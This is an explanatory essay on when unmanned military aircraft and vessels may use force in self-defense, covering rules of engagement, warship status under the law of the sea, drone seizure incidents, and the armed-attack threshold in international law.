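# Self-defense by unmanned military platforms and the risk of escalation

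## What self-defense means when nobody is aboard

An unmanned platform is a military aircraft, vessel or vehicle with no person aboard. Some are controlled remotely, others follow a programmed route, and a few can select and attack targets without a person's help. Armed forces use them to watch coasts and borders, follow ships and carry out strikes. At least 68 countries had built or acquired them by the late 2010s, according to a count by the Swedish peace institute SIPRI cited in *Unmanned Aerial Systems’ Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Opponents shoot these platforms down, ram them, jam them and sometimes seize them. Self-defense by an unmanned platform means force, used by the platform or on its behalf, to stop such an attack. Armed forces have not settled when they may use it.

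### The radar question

Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, illustrates the problem with a simple case in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense* (2016). An anti-aircraft battery tracks a crewed US aircraft with its fire-control radar, which is precise enough to guide a missile onto the aircraft. A launch may be seconds away. Under standing US orders, the crew may have the right to remove the threat by firing an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the radar's emissions. Lin then asks whether the operator of an armed drone, sitting in a building far away, may also destroy the radar if it tracks the drone along the same route.

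Lin left the question open, writing that the answer surely depends on circumstances and that armed forces would have to interpret or rewrite their rules once drones of all kinds came into wide use. Such drones are now widely used. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a US Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had set deadlines by early December for the work of setting it up.

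The doubt arises because the authority is meant to protect people. A commander under attack may fire without asking anyone because people in the unit could die before an answer came back. That reason applied fully in February 2026, when a US Navy fighter shot down an Iranian drone approaching the USS Abraham Lincoln, an aircraft carrier with thousands of people aboard (Toropin and Amiri, 2026, *US shoots down Iranian drone approaching aircraft carrier*). Lin's operator is safe whether or not the missile hits. The operator has no more time to decide than a pilot would, since the missile flies just as fast, but only a machine is lost if the operator hesitates, while a pilot might die. Soldiers are probably in or near the radar, too, so firing on it could kill people to save equipment.

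There is a decent case on the other side. US rules cover threats to life, but also attacks on designated property and force that impedes a mission. A battery that tracks a drone may later track a crewed aircraft on the same route. And an opponent who faces no consequences for shooting down one drone has little reason to spare the next, a worry that the CSIS researchers raised as an open question.

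On paper, US policy leans toward treating drones and crewed aircraft alike. The Pentagon classes its drones as military aircraft, which suggests that an attack on one should bring the same response as an attack on a crewed aircraft. When the CSIS researchers put four scenarios to current and former operators and policymakers, most began by saying just that, but their answers diverged as the discussion went deeper. One reason is that commanders often choose drones for missions too risky for a crew because losing a drone matters less. They have already accepted that the drone might not come back, which makes it harder to argue that its loss justifies the same force as the loss of a crew. The argument can still be made, because accepting the risk of losing a drone does not mean consenting to an attack on it.

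### Who or what pulls the trigger

Lin's drone is remotely operated, which means a person at a distance makes each decision to fire. A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and engages targets with no further human action. All three terms refer to the decision to fire, not to how the platform steers. A boat that crosses an ocean by itself may carry a gun that only a person can fire, or no gun at all.

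The Pentagon draws similar lines in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, but uses "semi-autonomous" for a weapon that can engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* shows how much these categories depend on orders as well as engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", supervising with the power to intervene. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still had to make the final call on each engagement, so users kept the drones under tighter human control than the hardware required. Similarly, a change of settings and orders could turn a remotely operated defensive gun on an unmanned boat into an autonomous weapon without any physical change to the gun.

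Machines that attack radars without a person choosing the target also predate Lin's question. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar emitters from the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this widely shared definition also covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. So the missile in Lin's question already does part of the target selection, and the pilot decides whether to launch it.

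Governments do not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. In 2026 a group of government experts, meeting under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons. It adds to the usual wording a condition that the system can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this is still too broad, because a system built to hit only equipment can kill people when debris falls on them. Their objection applies to platform defense. Over a city, falling debris could kill people even if a drone's gun shot only at incoming missiles, which looks like the least troubling use of an autonomous weapon.

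The US definitions may also change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum directed the secretary of defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

### Orders and law

Rules of engagement are a state's orders to its forces on when, where and how they may use force. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a manual for US military lawyers, lists three purposes for them: to pass guidance on force from the president and the secretary of defense to deployed units, to control the transition from peace to combat, and to help with planning. They combine law with policy, so a government can forbid its forces to do something the law would allow. Other countries and alliances also use them. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, Italy, publishes a handbook on drafting them that any nation or group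 of nations can use.

US rules distinguish three kinds of self-defense, which Corn, in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, treats together as the standing authority on which American forces rely. National self-defense protects the country, its forces and, in certain circumstances, its citizens and their property. Unit self-defense is a commander's authority to protect the unit and friendly forces nearby. Individual self-defense is a service member's authority to protect himself or herself. Without a crew, individual self-defense no longer applies, because there is no individual on the platform to protect. National self-defense still applies, at least in principle, because a government can regard a drone as part of its forces. Lin's question matters for unit self-defense, which depends on whether an empty aircraft counts as part of the "unit" that its commander must defend or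 as equipment that the unit owns.

Under these rules, a hostile act or hostile intent can justify force. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against a state's forces or other protected persons or property. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, which a commander infers from behavior. A missile in flight is a hostile act. A fire-control radar pointed at an aircraft is evidence of hostile intent, but the battery's crew may be training or trying to frighten the aircraft away rather than getting ready to shoot.

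The orders rest on two bodies of international law, and mixing them up causes much confusion. *Jus ad bellum* governs when a state may use force against another state. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans such force, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defense against force that amounts to an "armed attack". The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, governs how the parties may use force once a conflict exists.

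*Use of Unmanned Systems to Combat Terrorism* lists several objections to American counterterrorism strikes. One objection is to using force at all: a drone strike inside another country without its consent violates Article 2(4). Another is to how the attacker uses force, and holds that the strikes breach principles of humanitarian law even if the right of self-defense applies. These objections are independent, so a state could answer either one successfully and still fail to answer the other.

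Proportionality in self-defense concerns how much force it takes to end a threat, while in the law of armed conflict it concerns how the harm an attack may cause to civilians compares with the military advantage. The copy of the US standing rules that the Department of Defense (2023) released under the Freedom of Information Act includes a warning against confusing the two meanings.

The distinction also shows that Lin's question is hard during patrols over international waters, standoffs and shaky ceasefires, when armed forces meet but have no general license to shoot at each other. In an armed conflict already under way, an enemy fire-control radar is ordinarily a lawful target whether or not it has illuminated anything, so a drone operator doesn't need to invoke self-defense to attack it.

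### What an attacked platform can do

The operator's options range from firing at the radar to only keeping the cameras running and the data link open until the platform is lost. Even the passive option can yield a record of who attacked, with what, and on which side of a boundary. For a surveillance drone, that record may make up for much of the loss of the airframe.

The operator can also evade by turning away, diving, speeding up or leaving the area. US rules have long allowed something similar for satellites, which also have nobody aboard. The 2005 rules that the Department of Defense released permit any commander who controls a satellite to protect it by maneuvering it, re-orienting it or switching it off.

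The next step is a warning by radio, light or loudspeaker, which US forces are supposed to give when time allows. Warnings work less well when one side is unmanned. The CSIS researchers noted that a drone's remote pilot may not feel threatened by a show of force and may not even be able to see it. When an unmanned boat broadcasts a warning, the people closing in on the boat may doubt that a human is behind the message.

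Jamming interferes with the attacker's radar, the missile's guidance or the link between them. Its effects usually end when the jammer stops, which makes it attractive to a commander who wants to save the platform without leaving wreckage. Under US rules for space, a commander who has to act against a threat to a satellite should likewise favor localized, reversible and temporary effects.

Destroying an incoming missile or drone uses force against an object and may well hurt nobody. That option disappears when the "weapon" has a crew, as when a patrol boat rams an unmanned vessel or sailors try to throw a line over it. Stopping the boat then means firing at or near people, so defending against the weapon is the same as firing on the attacker.

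Lin discusses the case of firing on the attacker. This may be the only measure that ends the threat to the platform and to whatever follows it, but it is also the most likely to kill. An unarmed surveillance drone cannot fire on an attacker itself, although an escorting fighter or a nearby ship can do so on its behalf.

Force within this range, used by or for the platform against its attacker, is return fire as long as the attack is still going on. Retaliation is force that a government or senior commander orders after the attack is over, to punish or to deter. An example is the strikes on Iran that President Trump approved and then called off in June 2019, after the loss of a Global Hawk surveillance drone. Return fire can still save the platform, while retaliation comes too late for that but leaves hours or days to weigh the consequences.

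Official statements do not always follow this distinction. In May 2026, during a ceasefire, Iran shot down a US MQ-1 drone that, by the American account, was over international waters. *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026), an announcement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, describes the US response over a weekend as "self-defense strikes". Fighter aircraft destroyed Iranian air defenses, a ground control station and two one-way attack drones. The MQ-1 was already lost, so by the definitions here the aircraft were not returning fire on its behalf. CENTCOM described the two attack drones as clear threats to passing ships, and destroying a weapon that threatens a ship is defense of the ship. The strikes on the air defenses are harder to classify because they could have been punishment for the shootdown, protection against another,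 or quite possibly both.

### Three questions

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a confrontation, through more force, more places or more participants. Sometimes a government chooses to escalate. Escalation is inadvertent when whoever takes an action does not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. Unmanned platforms can lead to inadvertent escalation in at least two ways, neither of which requires anyone to act in bad faith. A battery commander may shoot down a drone as a low-risk signal, reasoning that nobody will die, and find that its owner regards the act as an attack on a military aircraft. Or Lin's operator may destroy the radar as a routine protective measure, while the government that owns the radar has lost people and concludes that the other side was the first to kill.

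Lin's question contains three others, each of which needs its own answer. The first is whether force is lawful, given what the platform is, where it is and what the attacker has done to it. The second is who or what decides to use that force, which could be a remote operator, a more senior commander, or software acting on permission given in advance. The third is what the other side does after a machine with nobody aboard has fired on its people. Force may be lawful but forbidden by orders, and a weapon can fire quickly enough to save the platform but still be unreliable at identifying a radar crew's intentions.

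## The legal status of unmanned aircraft and vessels

Whether a state may use force to protect a platform depends partly on the platform's legal status. A drifting instrument that belongs to a foreign government may have sovereign immunity, which means that other states may not board, search, seize or otherwise interfere with it. If it has no immunity, a sailor who pulls it out of the sea may only be removing a hazard. In peacetime, status therefore decides whether taking or damaging an unmanned platform wrongs the state that owns it. In a war at sea, it also affects what the platform may do, because only warships have the right to attack enemy forces or to stop and search merchant ships.

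An unlawful seizure does not by itself entitle the owner to shoot. A government can protest, demand its property back and claim compensation even if the seizure falls well short of an armed attack.

### Aircraft

The law is clearer for aircraft than for vessels. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, distinguishes civil aircraft from state aircraft, meaning those in military, customs or police service. It exempts state aircraft from most of its rules but forbids them to fly over another country without that country's permission. These provisions apply whether or not a pilot is aboard.

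Under the *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (U.S. Navy, 2022), an aircraft is military if armed forces operate it, it carries their markings, a member of the armed forces commands it, and a crew under military discipline controls, mans or preprograms it. A drone that flies a preprogrammed route with nobody at the controls can therefore qualify. The handbook gives unmanned military aircraft the same navigational rights as crewed ones and the same immunity from foreign search and inspection.

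How a drone may use these rights depends on where it is. A state's airspace covers its land and its territorial sea, a belt of water up to 12 nautical miles wide. Beyond that belt, military aircraft of all kinds may fly freely if they show due regard for others, and the United States rejects the wider "security zones" that some coastal states claim in peacetime. Inside a foreign state's airspace, a drone needs that state's permission. Ships have a right of "innocent passage" through a foreign territorial sea, provided they don't threaten or spy on the coastal state, but aircraft have no such right. However, both ships and aircraft may cross international straits such as Hormuz without permission. They have to keep moving, so a surveillance drone that circles over a strait is hard to describe as in transit.

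Governments usually argue over where a drone was, and rarely over whether it was a military aircraft. This is why CENTCOM said that the MQ-1 Iran shot down in May 2026 was over international waters. A drone that enters another state's airspace without permission is still a military aircraft, but that state can order it out and may be able to use force. According to the handbook, a coastal state should first explain its complaint and allow a reasonable time for an answer. This works with a drone only if a remote operator is listening on the right frequency.

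### The warship test

At sea, the argument is about whether an unmanned vessel itself can be a warship. Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and bears marks of its nationality. It must be commanded by a government-commissioned officer whose name appears on the service list, and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The United States has never joined the convention but accepts this definition as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

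The wording of Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea stems from the rules against privateers, private ships that governments once licensed to attack enemy trade. The Paris Declaration of 1856 abolished privateering, and a 1907 Hague convention set conditions for turning merchant ships into warships. Article 29 largely repeats those conditions.

The legal status of an unmanned vessel depends first on whether it is a ship, a term the Law of the Sea Convention does not define. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*, observe that the convention seems to be written for ships with people aboard, since it obliges states to put a qualified master, officers and crew in charge of each ship. Other treaties use broader definitions. One pollution treaty covers vessels "of any type whatsoever", and the international collision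 rules cover any craft that can be used for transportation on water.

Even the collision rules leave room for dispute over whether drones are a means of transportation. Valencia (2022) argues in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules* that most US Navy drones obviously are not. In *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, Takeo Imura, a legal adviser to Japan's navy, finds it difficult to imagine a ship that transports nothing and points out that unmanned vessels also carry payloads, such as the exchangeable instruments on a research drone.

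Governments could settle this through their practice, because how states apply a treaty can count toward its meaning. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, found that the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand all treat uncrewed craft as ships or vessels in at least some situations. Britain registered 23 of them in 2021 alone. But these five countries are close allies with similar interests, and Fletcher and colleagues concluded that there was not yet enough common ground for a customary rule.

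An unmanned vessel can easily meet the requirements to belong to the armed forces and bear national markings. A navy can put its ensign on a surface boat, and Imura suggests painting a flag on an underwater one.

The command requirement is harder to meet, though mostly for vessels that nobody supervises. No treaty defines "command", and *From technology to law*, a recent article on sea drones in a Red Cross law journal, finds that neither the ordinary nor the military meaning of the word requires the commander to be in the same place as the vessel. An officer ashore can therefore command a boat that a person steers or monitors. The article concludes that a fully autonomous vessel does not meet the requirement, because software cannot hold an officer's commission. Imura reaches the same conclusion on the grounds that a commander has to be aware of what happens under his or her command, and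 may not be when the machine decides alone.

The second edition of the *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (US Naval War College, 2025) takes the opposite position. *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by James Kraska, who co-wrote the manual, reports that even a vessel operating independently of human decisions may have a commander and crew on another ship or ashore. That seems reasonable for a craft that follows a survey route its commander approved. It is much less convincing for one that picks its own targets, since the commander may learn about an attack only afterward.

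Lawyers disagree most about the crew requirement. *From technology to law* reads "manned by a crew" as requiring people physically on board, which excludes every fully unmanned vessel. Schmitt and Goddard also think the plain text excludes them. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German law professor and another Newport author, disagrees in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. In his view, the rule is about discipline, because it arose from privateers often sailing with criminals whom no navy controlled. He argues that sailors at a console ashore are under the same discipline as sailors at sea. Imura accepts this argument for vessels that people operate or supervise.

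The history explains the purpose of the rule better than the literal reading does. In 1907 every crew was aboard its ship, so the drafters never had to decide whether a crew ashore would count. The literal reading also leads to an odd result under the Red Cross journal article's own reasoning, because a sea drone could be a warship with only a gun crew aboard, but not with the same gunners ashore. Still, states agreed to the word "manned", and a new meaning needs wider acceptance than it has so far.

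### Ship, warship, equipment or weapon

The United States takes the broadest view. Its 2017 handbook called unmanned boats and submersibles "sovereign immune craft". The 2022 edition also allows the navy to designate one as a USS, a commissioned ship, if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew mans it "by remote or other means". Cynthia Parmley and Raul Pedrozo of the Naval War College, which led the revision, explain in the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) that an unmanned craft may take part in hostilities only if the chief of naval operations designates it as a warship, or if it sets out from a warship and acts as an extension of that ship.

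The Newport Manual supports this position. Its first edition recognizes that states may commission unmanned warships with immunity and the right to fight, according to a 2023 Defense One article by experts who wrote it. The group came from Australia, Germany, India, Japan, Britain and the United States, but it was partly self-selected, so its agreement may not reflect a broad consensus. Some members had left a separate project to update the San Remo Manual, an older guide to the same law. Heintschel von Heinegg says they were unhappy with the slow pace and the limits on changing its rules. He also reports "considerable opposition" among the San Remo experts to treating certain unmanned systems as warships.

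A Chinese research initiative on the South China Sea published Valencia's criticism, and he is affiliated with a Chinese institute in the same field. The criticism sets out arguments that Beijing could use, but it is not a government statement. Valencia objects that the United States is making law by itself, through a handbook, under a convention it has not ratified. He calls the status of naval drones a "grey area" and warns that if enough coastal states banned military drones from the zones they claim, the ban could become customary law. He advises Washington to negotiate the rules with other naval powers, especially Russia and China.

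Schmitt and Goddard hold that an unmanned craft may be a ship but cannot, for now, be a warship. This makes little difference in peacetime, because government ships on noncommercial service have practically the same immunity as warships. A craft that is not a ship may still be immune as state property, a principle they describe as well established but poorly understood. They consider the US claim to immunity sound on that basis.

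Small craft could also be treated as equipment of a parent ship, like the inflatable boat that carries a boarding party. When a warship sends out drones to watch for ships trying to slip through a blockade, the warship is still the one enforcing the blockade. The German navy's 2002 manual also ties a drone's immunity to that of the ship controlling it. Under the US handbook, however, a small boat's status does not depend on the vessel that launched it.

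Lastly, some unmanned craft may simply be weapons. The 2025 Newport Manual puts the remotely controlled, expendable explosive boats that Russia and Ukraine use in this category. Ukraine usually calls its Magura boats drones or weapons and does not appear to have registered them as ships. *From technology to law* would extend the category to all armed sea drones with nobody aboard. It objects to the manual's reliance on expendability, which Article 29 does not mention.

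The practical differences are as follows.

| Status | Protection from seizure in peacetime | Passage through a foreign territorial sea | Role in a war at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | Full immunity | Yes, if innocent | May attack and may stop merchant ships |
| Government ship, but not a warship | Practically the same immunity | Yes, if innocent | No right to attack on its own account |
| Equipment of a parent ship | Immune as state property (US view) or through the controlling ship (German view) | No right of its own | Extends what the parent warship may do |
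| Weapon | None from its classification, but perhaps some as state property | No right | The state may use it like a torpedo or mine |

The last column matters for self-defense because the law of armed conflict defines an attack as violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". An unmanned patrol boat that fires back at an enemy ship in wartime is therefore attacking it. If the boat is not a warship, it has no right of its own to do so. Its gun could count as part of a parent warship's armament, but Schmitt and Goddard insist that the parent must really be in control. That condition is harder to meet when the boat patrols alone for weeks. Some specialists would let an unmanned craft attack, whether or not it is a warship, if it belongs to the armed forces, carries military markings, and has people under military discipline controlling or deploying it.

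The US has already used the same type of vessel in more than one of these categories. In July 2026, three Corsairs, 24-foot autonomous boats, struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base, the first time US forces had used sea drones in combat, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. On a one-way mission of this kind, a Corsair fits the Newport Manual's description of a weapon, so the attack didn't require an unmanned warship. But in June a Corsair had served as a boat, picking up the crew of a crashed Apache helicopter. A Corsair's classification apparently has to depend on its mission, which a coastal state can't easily determine as the vessel approaches.

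### The glider near USNS Bowditch

The best-known seizure involved a platform that could not have defended itself. On December 15, 2016, the US survey ship Bowditch was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese navy submarine rescue vessel launched a small boat, which picked up one of the gliders, according to the Defense Department news report *Chinese Seize US Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk). The Bowditch's crew radioed several times to demand it back. According to the Pentagon's account in 6abc's *US Demands Return of Drone Seized by Chinese*, the Chinese ship answered only that it was "returning to normal operations", then pulled away.

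The Pentagon protested the next day. It called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel of the United States" and described it as unclassified equipment for measuring salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound (Small Wars Journal, *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Incident*, 2016). China's defense ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and examined it to keep shipping safe. On December 19 the Chinese ship handed the glider over to the destroyer USS Mustin near where it had taken it (DoD News, *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook*, 2016).

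The American wording was careful, because the glider would have failed the warship test on almost any reading. Civilian contractors were operating it, according to the Associated Press report in FOX 13 Seattle's *Pentagon says China has returned unmanned underwater drone*, so it had no crew under military discipline, even ashore. The Bowditch is an auxiliary, a noncombat ship in government service, so it is not a warship either. The Pentagon still claimed somewhat more than it needed to by calling the glider a "vessel", because the seizure would have been just as wrongful if the glider had been immune only as state property.

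The strongest argument on China's side is that the Law of the Sea Convention lets a coastal state control marine scientific research within 200 nautical miles of its shore. Valencia argues that this covers scientific equipment regardless of how its owner describes the work, while the United States holds that military surveys are exempt. But even if Valencia is right, the Philippines had the best claim to object, because the glider was 50 miles from the Philippines. It is also not clear that a right to refuse consent to research includes a right to seize another navy's instruments.

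Armed self-defense would have achieved little. It would have meant shooting at sailors in a small boat to keep an unclassified glider that China returned in four days. China could examine the glider during that time, which is a reason to keep secrets off such craft. The Pentagon's emphasis on "unclassified" suggests that it had already done so.

### The Saildrones

Iran's seizures in 2022 are a better test, because American warships and a helicopter were able to intervene. Iran targeted the Saildrone Explorer, an unmanned surface vessel about seven meters long with sensors, radars and cameras. Around 11 p.m. on August 29, US forces saw the Shahid Baziar, an Iranian Revolutionary Guards support ship, towing one through the Persian Gulf. The nearby patrol ship USS Thunderbolt closed in, and a Sea Hawk helicopter joined from Bahrain. About four hours later the Iranians disconnected the towline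 and left, according to gCaptain's *Iran Busted Trying to Steal U.S. Navy Sea Drone*.

The US Navy said the boat was government property in international waters, with commercially available technology and no sensitive data, TRENDS MENA reported. As with the glider, the Navy pointed to ownership as the reason to leave the boat alone, and it also told Iran that there was little aboard worth taking.

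Three days later the Iranian frigate Jamaran lifted two more Saildrones out of the Red Sea. Iranian state television presented them as a danger to shipping. The US Navy answered that they were unarmed and, according to Seapower's *5th Fleet Ships Free Saildrone USVs from Iranian Navy Ship*, that they had been loitering at least four nautical miles from the nearest traffic lane. US ships stayed close to the frigate and kept talking to its crew "to deescalate the situation", according to a Navy statement quoted by TRENDS MENA. Iran released both craft at about eight the next morning.

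China and Iran both cited safety at sea, which makes more sense if the object is debris than if it is a ship. A naval officer who finds a crewed foreign vessel in a shipping lane radios it rather than removing it. Clear markings and a published registration would weaken the safety argument, even if they did not settle whether the craft was a warship.

If the Saildrones had carried guns, their only targets in August would have been a towline and the crewed ship towing with it. Shots at the line might have worked, but a gun on a small boat in a swell could easily have hit somebody. In September, two seven-meter boats would have faced a frigate able to destroy both. An armed Saildrone would also have been a more valuable prize and a more plausible hazard. The Thunderbolt already had far more force available than a Saildrone could carry, and the US Navy got the boat back after a few hours of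 pressure.

The case for arming the boats is stronger where no help is near. Both recoveries depended on crewed ships that could reach the scene, and a navy sends out unmanned boats partly to watch places where it has no ships to spare. A boat that could hold off a boarding party for an hour might survive until help came. But it could also start a fight with no American officer close enough to stop it, which is a serious risk to take for a craft that Iran had given back each time.

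### A capture in wartime

On September 8, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had seized a US underwater drone at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian media said it could map the seabed, detect mines and inspect submarine cables (The Korea Times, 2026). *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) noted that the drone's hull and markings suggested a Dive-LD, a submersible made by Anduril, and that Iran's close-up footage made it easy to identify.

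The two sides disagree about how Iran got the submersible. In a statement carried by Rudaw, the Guards described a "complex intelligence-led" operation to trap a modern submersible that the US military had received in 2025. CENTCOM said that the drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier while surveying regional waters in support of operations, and that it was an older model without sensitive data or classified sonar. Both accounts could be partly true, since Iran would still have had to find the submersible if it was drifting.

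The legal position was different from 2016 and 2022 because the United States and Iran had been at war since late February. Sovereign immunity does not protect military equipment from the enemy in an international armed conflict. Iran could lawfully attack the drone or keep it as booty of war, and ownership of booty passes without a court hearing. The United States could also have lawfully attacked the Iranian forces recovering it, without needing to claim self-defense. An American commander who knew where the drone was would still have had to decide whether a broken submersible was worth fighting over.

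## When an attack on an unmanned platform justifies force

In peacetime, a commander who sees another navy hauling away a submersible may use force to stop it only in self-defense. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace, and a state that uses it must report to the council immediately. Customary law adds that the force must be necessary and proportionate. A government whose drone comes under fire therefore has to show that the attack was grave enough to be an armed attack, that nothing short of force would deal with it, and that it used no more force than defense required.

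None of these conditions mentions a crew. But the leading cases involve ships and aircraft with people aboard, so lawyers have to infer from them how the law applies to an unmanned platform.

### The gravity threshold

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American support for rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, the International Court of Justice held that only "the most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks. The court looked to the "scale and effects" of an operation, and held that a "mere frontier incident" does not qualify. A state can therefore suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to respond with force. Haque and Ingber, in Just Security's *Iran’s Shifting Views on Self-Defense and ‘Intraterritorial’ Force*, explain that this gap is deliberate. It limits states to non-military responses to minor provocations, so that small clashes have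 a chance to end without more violence.

The court came closer to addressing the loss of a single military platform in *Oil Platforms*, a case that arose from the Iran-Iraq war. In October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker under the US flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later American destroyers wrecked two Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988 the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine that injured ten sailors, and the United States destroyed more oil platforms in a larger operation that also sank or wrecked two Iranian frigates. The United States reported both actions to the Security Council as self-defense, but the International Court of Justice (2003) held that neither attack on the platforms qualified.

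The court did "not exclude the possibility" that the mining of one military vessel might be enough to trigger self-defense. Lawyers often treat that as the minimum. It offers little guidance on drones, because the mined ship, the Roberts, had a crew, ten of whom were hurt, and even then the court would not commit itself. Just Security's *Top Expert Backgrounder*, a legal analysis of the US-Iranian crisis of June 2019, concludes that an attack on a drone that puts no lives at risk falls well below this level.

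Much of the American case failed for lack of proof, though. The court required the United States to prove that Iran had carried out the attacks. The Americans had no fragments of the missile that hit the Sea Isle City, and their satellite images of the supposed launch sites were unclear. One witness who said he saw a missile pass overhead testified only ten years later. The mines near the Roberts carried Iranian serial numbers, which the court called "highly suggestive" but not conclusive, because Iraq was laying mines too. A drone's owner may be better placed, because a state that shoots down a drone often announces it, and the owner then mainly has to prove where the drone was. A recorded track can help, but it comes from the side making the claim, and the other side usually has its own radar track.

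### The American position and its critics

The United States denies that the gap exists. In its view, any illegal use of force can trigger self-defense, and gravity affects only how much force a state may use in reply. William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, defended this view in 2004 in response to *Oil Platforms*. He argued that a gravity threshold would encourage states to mount series of small attacks in the hope of avoiding a defensive response, and that states that had to wait until attacks became grave would end up responding with much greater force.

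Taft's argument seems to fit drones well, since each one is a small target whose loss an owner may decide to tolerate. But Taft spoke of attacks "with deadly force", and Harold Koh, a later legal adviser, said in 2012 that there was "no threshold for a use of deadly force" to qualify as an armed attack. A missile can kill, but it is a stretch to say that somebody used deadly force against an empty aircraft. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual avoids this difficulty by saying that self-defense "potentially applies against any illegal use of force". The word "potentially" leaves room to decide that a particular drone isn't worth using force over.

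In a criticism published by a Chinese research initiative, Valencia objects that the US Navy's 2022 handbook lowers the bar for self-defense by rejecting the "most grave" test. The handbook rejects the test in its discussion of cyber operations, but the reasoning applies to any kind of force. As with warship status, he objects mainly to how the United States makes law, which does not show that the lower threshold is wrong. The American position is also much older than the handbook. According to the Just Security backgrounder, however, it is not widely accepted, though Japan may be moving toward it.

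The better objection is that the American view could lead to escalation if both sides adopt it. In *Oil Platforms*, Iran argued that an armed attack is narrower than an unlawful use of force. After shooting down a US drone in 2019, however, it invoked Article 51 against an aircraft that it accused only of spying. Haque and Ingber point out that this moved Iran toward the American position. If an intrusion by an unarmed drone is an armed attack, and so is shooting the drone down, two governments that disagree about a boundary by a mile or so can each claim a right to fire first.

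Haque and Ingber find general agreement that a state may shoot down an unarmed drone inside its own borders, at least after a warning where one is feasible. They differ on the reason. Ingber holds that such force is not directed against another state's territory or independence, while Haque thinks it probably belongs to a state's domestic affairs, outside the "international relations" covered by the UN Charter's ban on force. Opinio Juris' *The Global Hawk Incident* (2019) rejects the comparison with policing and applies the law on the use of force to Iran's shootdown wherever the drone was. This disagreement does not arise over international waters, because the coastal state has no airspace there to police.

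### What the absence of a crew changes

Destroying another state's military aircraft is a use of force, whether or not a pilot is aboard. In the Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Turkish Drone Shootdown Over Syria and the Jus Ad Bellum* (2023), William Biggerstaff, a military professor at the US Naval War College, finds "little question" about that. The dispute is over whether destroying the aircraft is also an armed attack.

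Those who think an attack on an unmanned aircraft justifies force can start from the aircraft's status. Lawyers accept that military units and installations abroad represent the state for purposes of self-defense, so an attack on them is an attack on the state even if it happens outside the state's territory. It isn't obvious why that should depend on whether anyone is aboard. In 2019 the Stanford legal scholar Allen Weiner said, in remarks that the IELR Blog quoted, that the United States could use necessary and proportionate force in response to an attack on its drone if the drone had been in international airspace.

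As navies replace crewed ships with unmanned ones, a rule that ignored attacks on unmanned platforms would also let an opponent sink a growing part of a fleet without it counting as an armed attack. That result would be hard to defend if an opponent destroyed twenty unmanned warships in one night. "Scale and effects" therefore has to include military and economic damage, and a lack of casualties doesn't always rule out an armed attack.

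The absence of a crew counts heavily when the loss is one surveillance drone. Nobody was in danger, money can replace the aircraft, and the law already offers remedies. The state that owns the drone can protest, demand compensation, or take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade commitment. Countermeasures are acts that would normally breach an obligation to another state but are lawful when used to make that state stop or repair a wrong. Under the accepted rules, they may not involve force. Seizing an unmanned boat intact is an even weaker basis for self-defense, because nothing has been destroyed.

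The loss of a single unarmed drone is probably an armed attack under the American test but probably not under the court's. No court has ruled on where a large unmanned warship falls on the scale between a single drone and a fleet.

### Necessity and the clock

Even a government that accepts the American threshold has to show that it needed to use force. Under the Pentagon's manual, necessity means "that no reasonable alternative means of redress are available". Diplomacy must have failed or have no reasonable prospect of stopping the attack. The International Court of Justice regards the requirement as "strict and objective", and allowed the United States no discretion in judging it.

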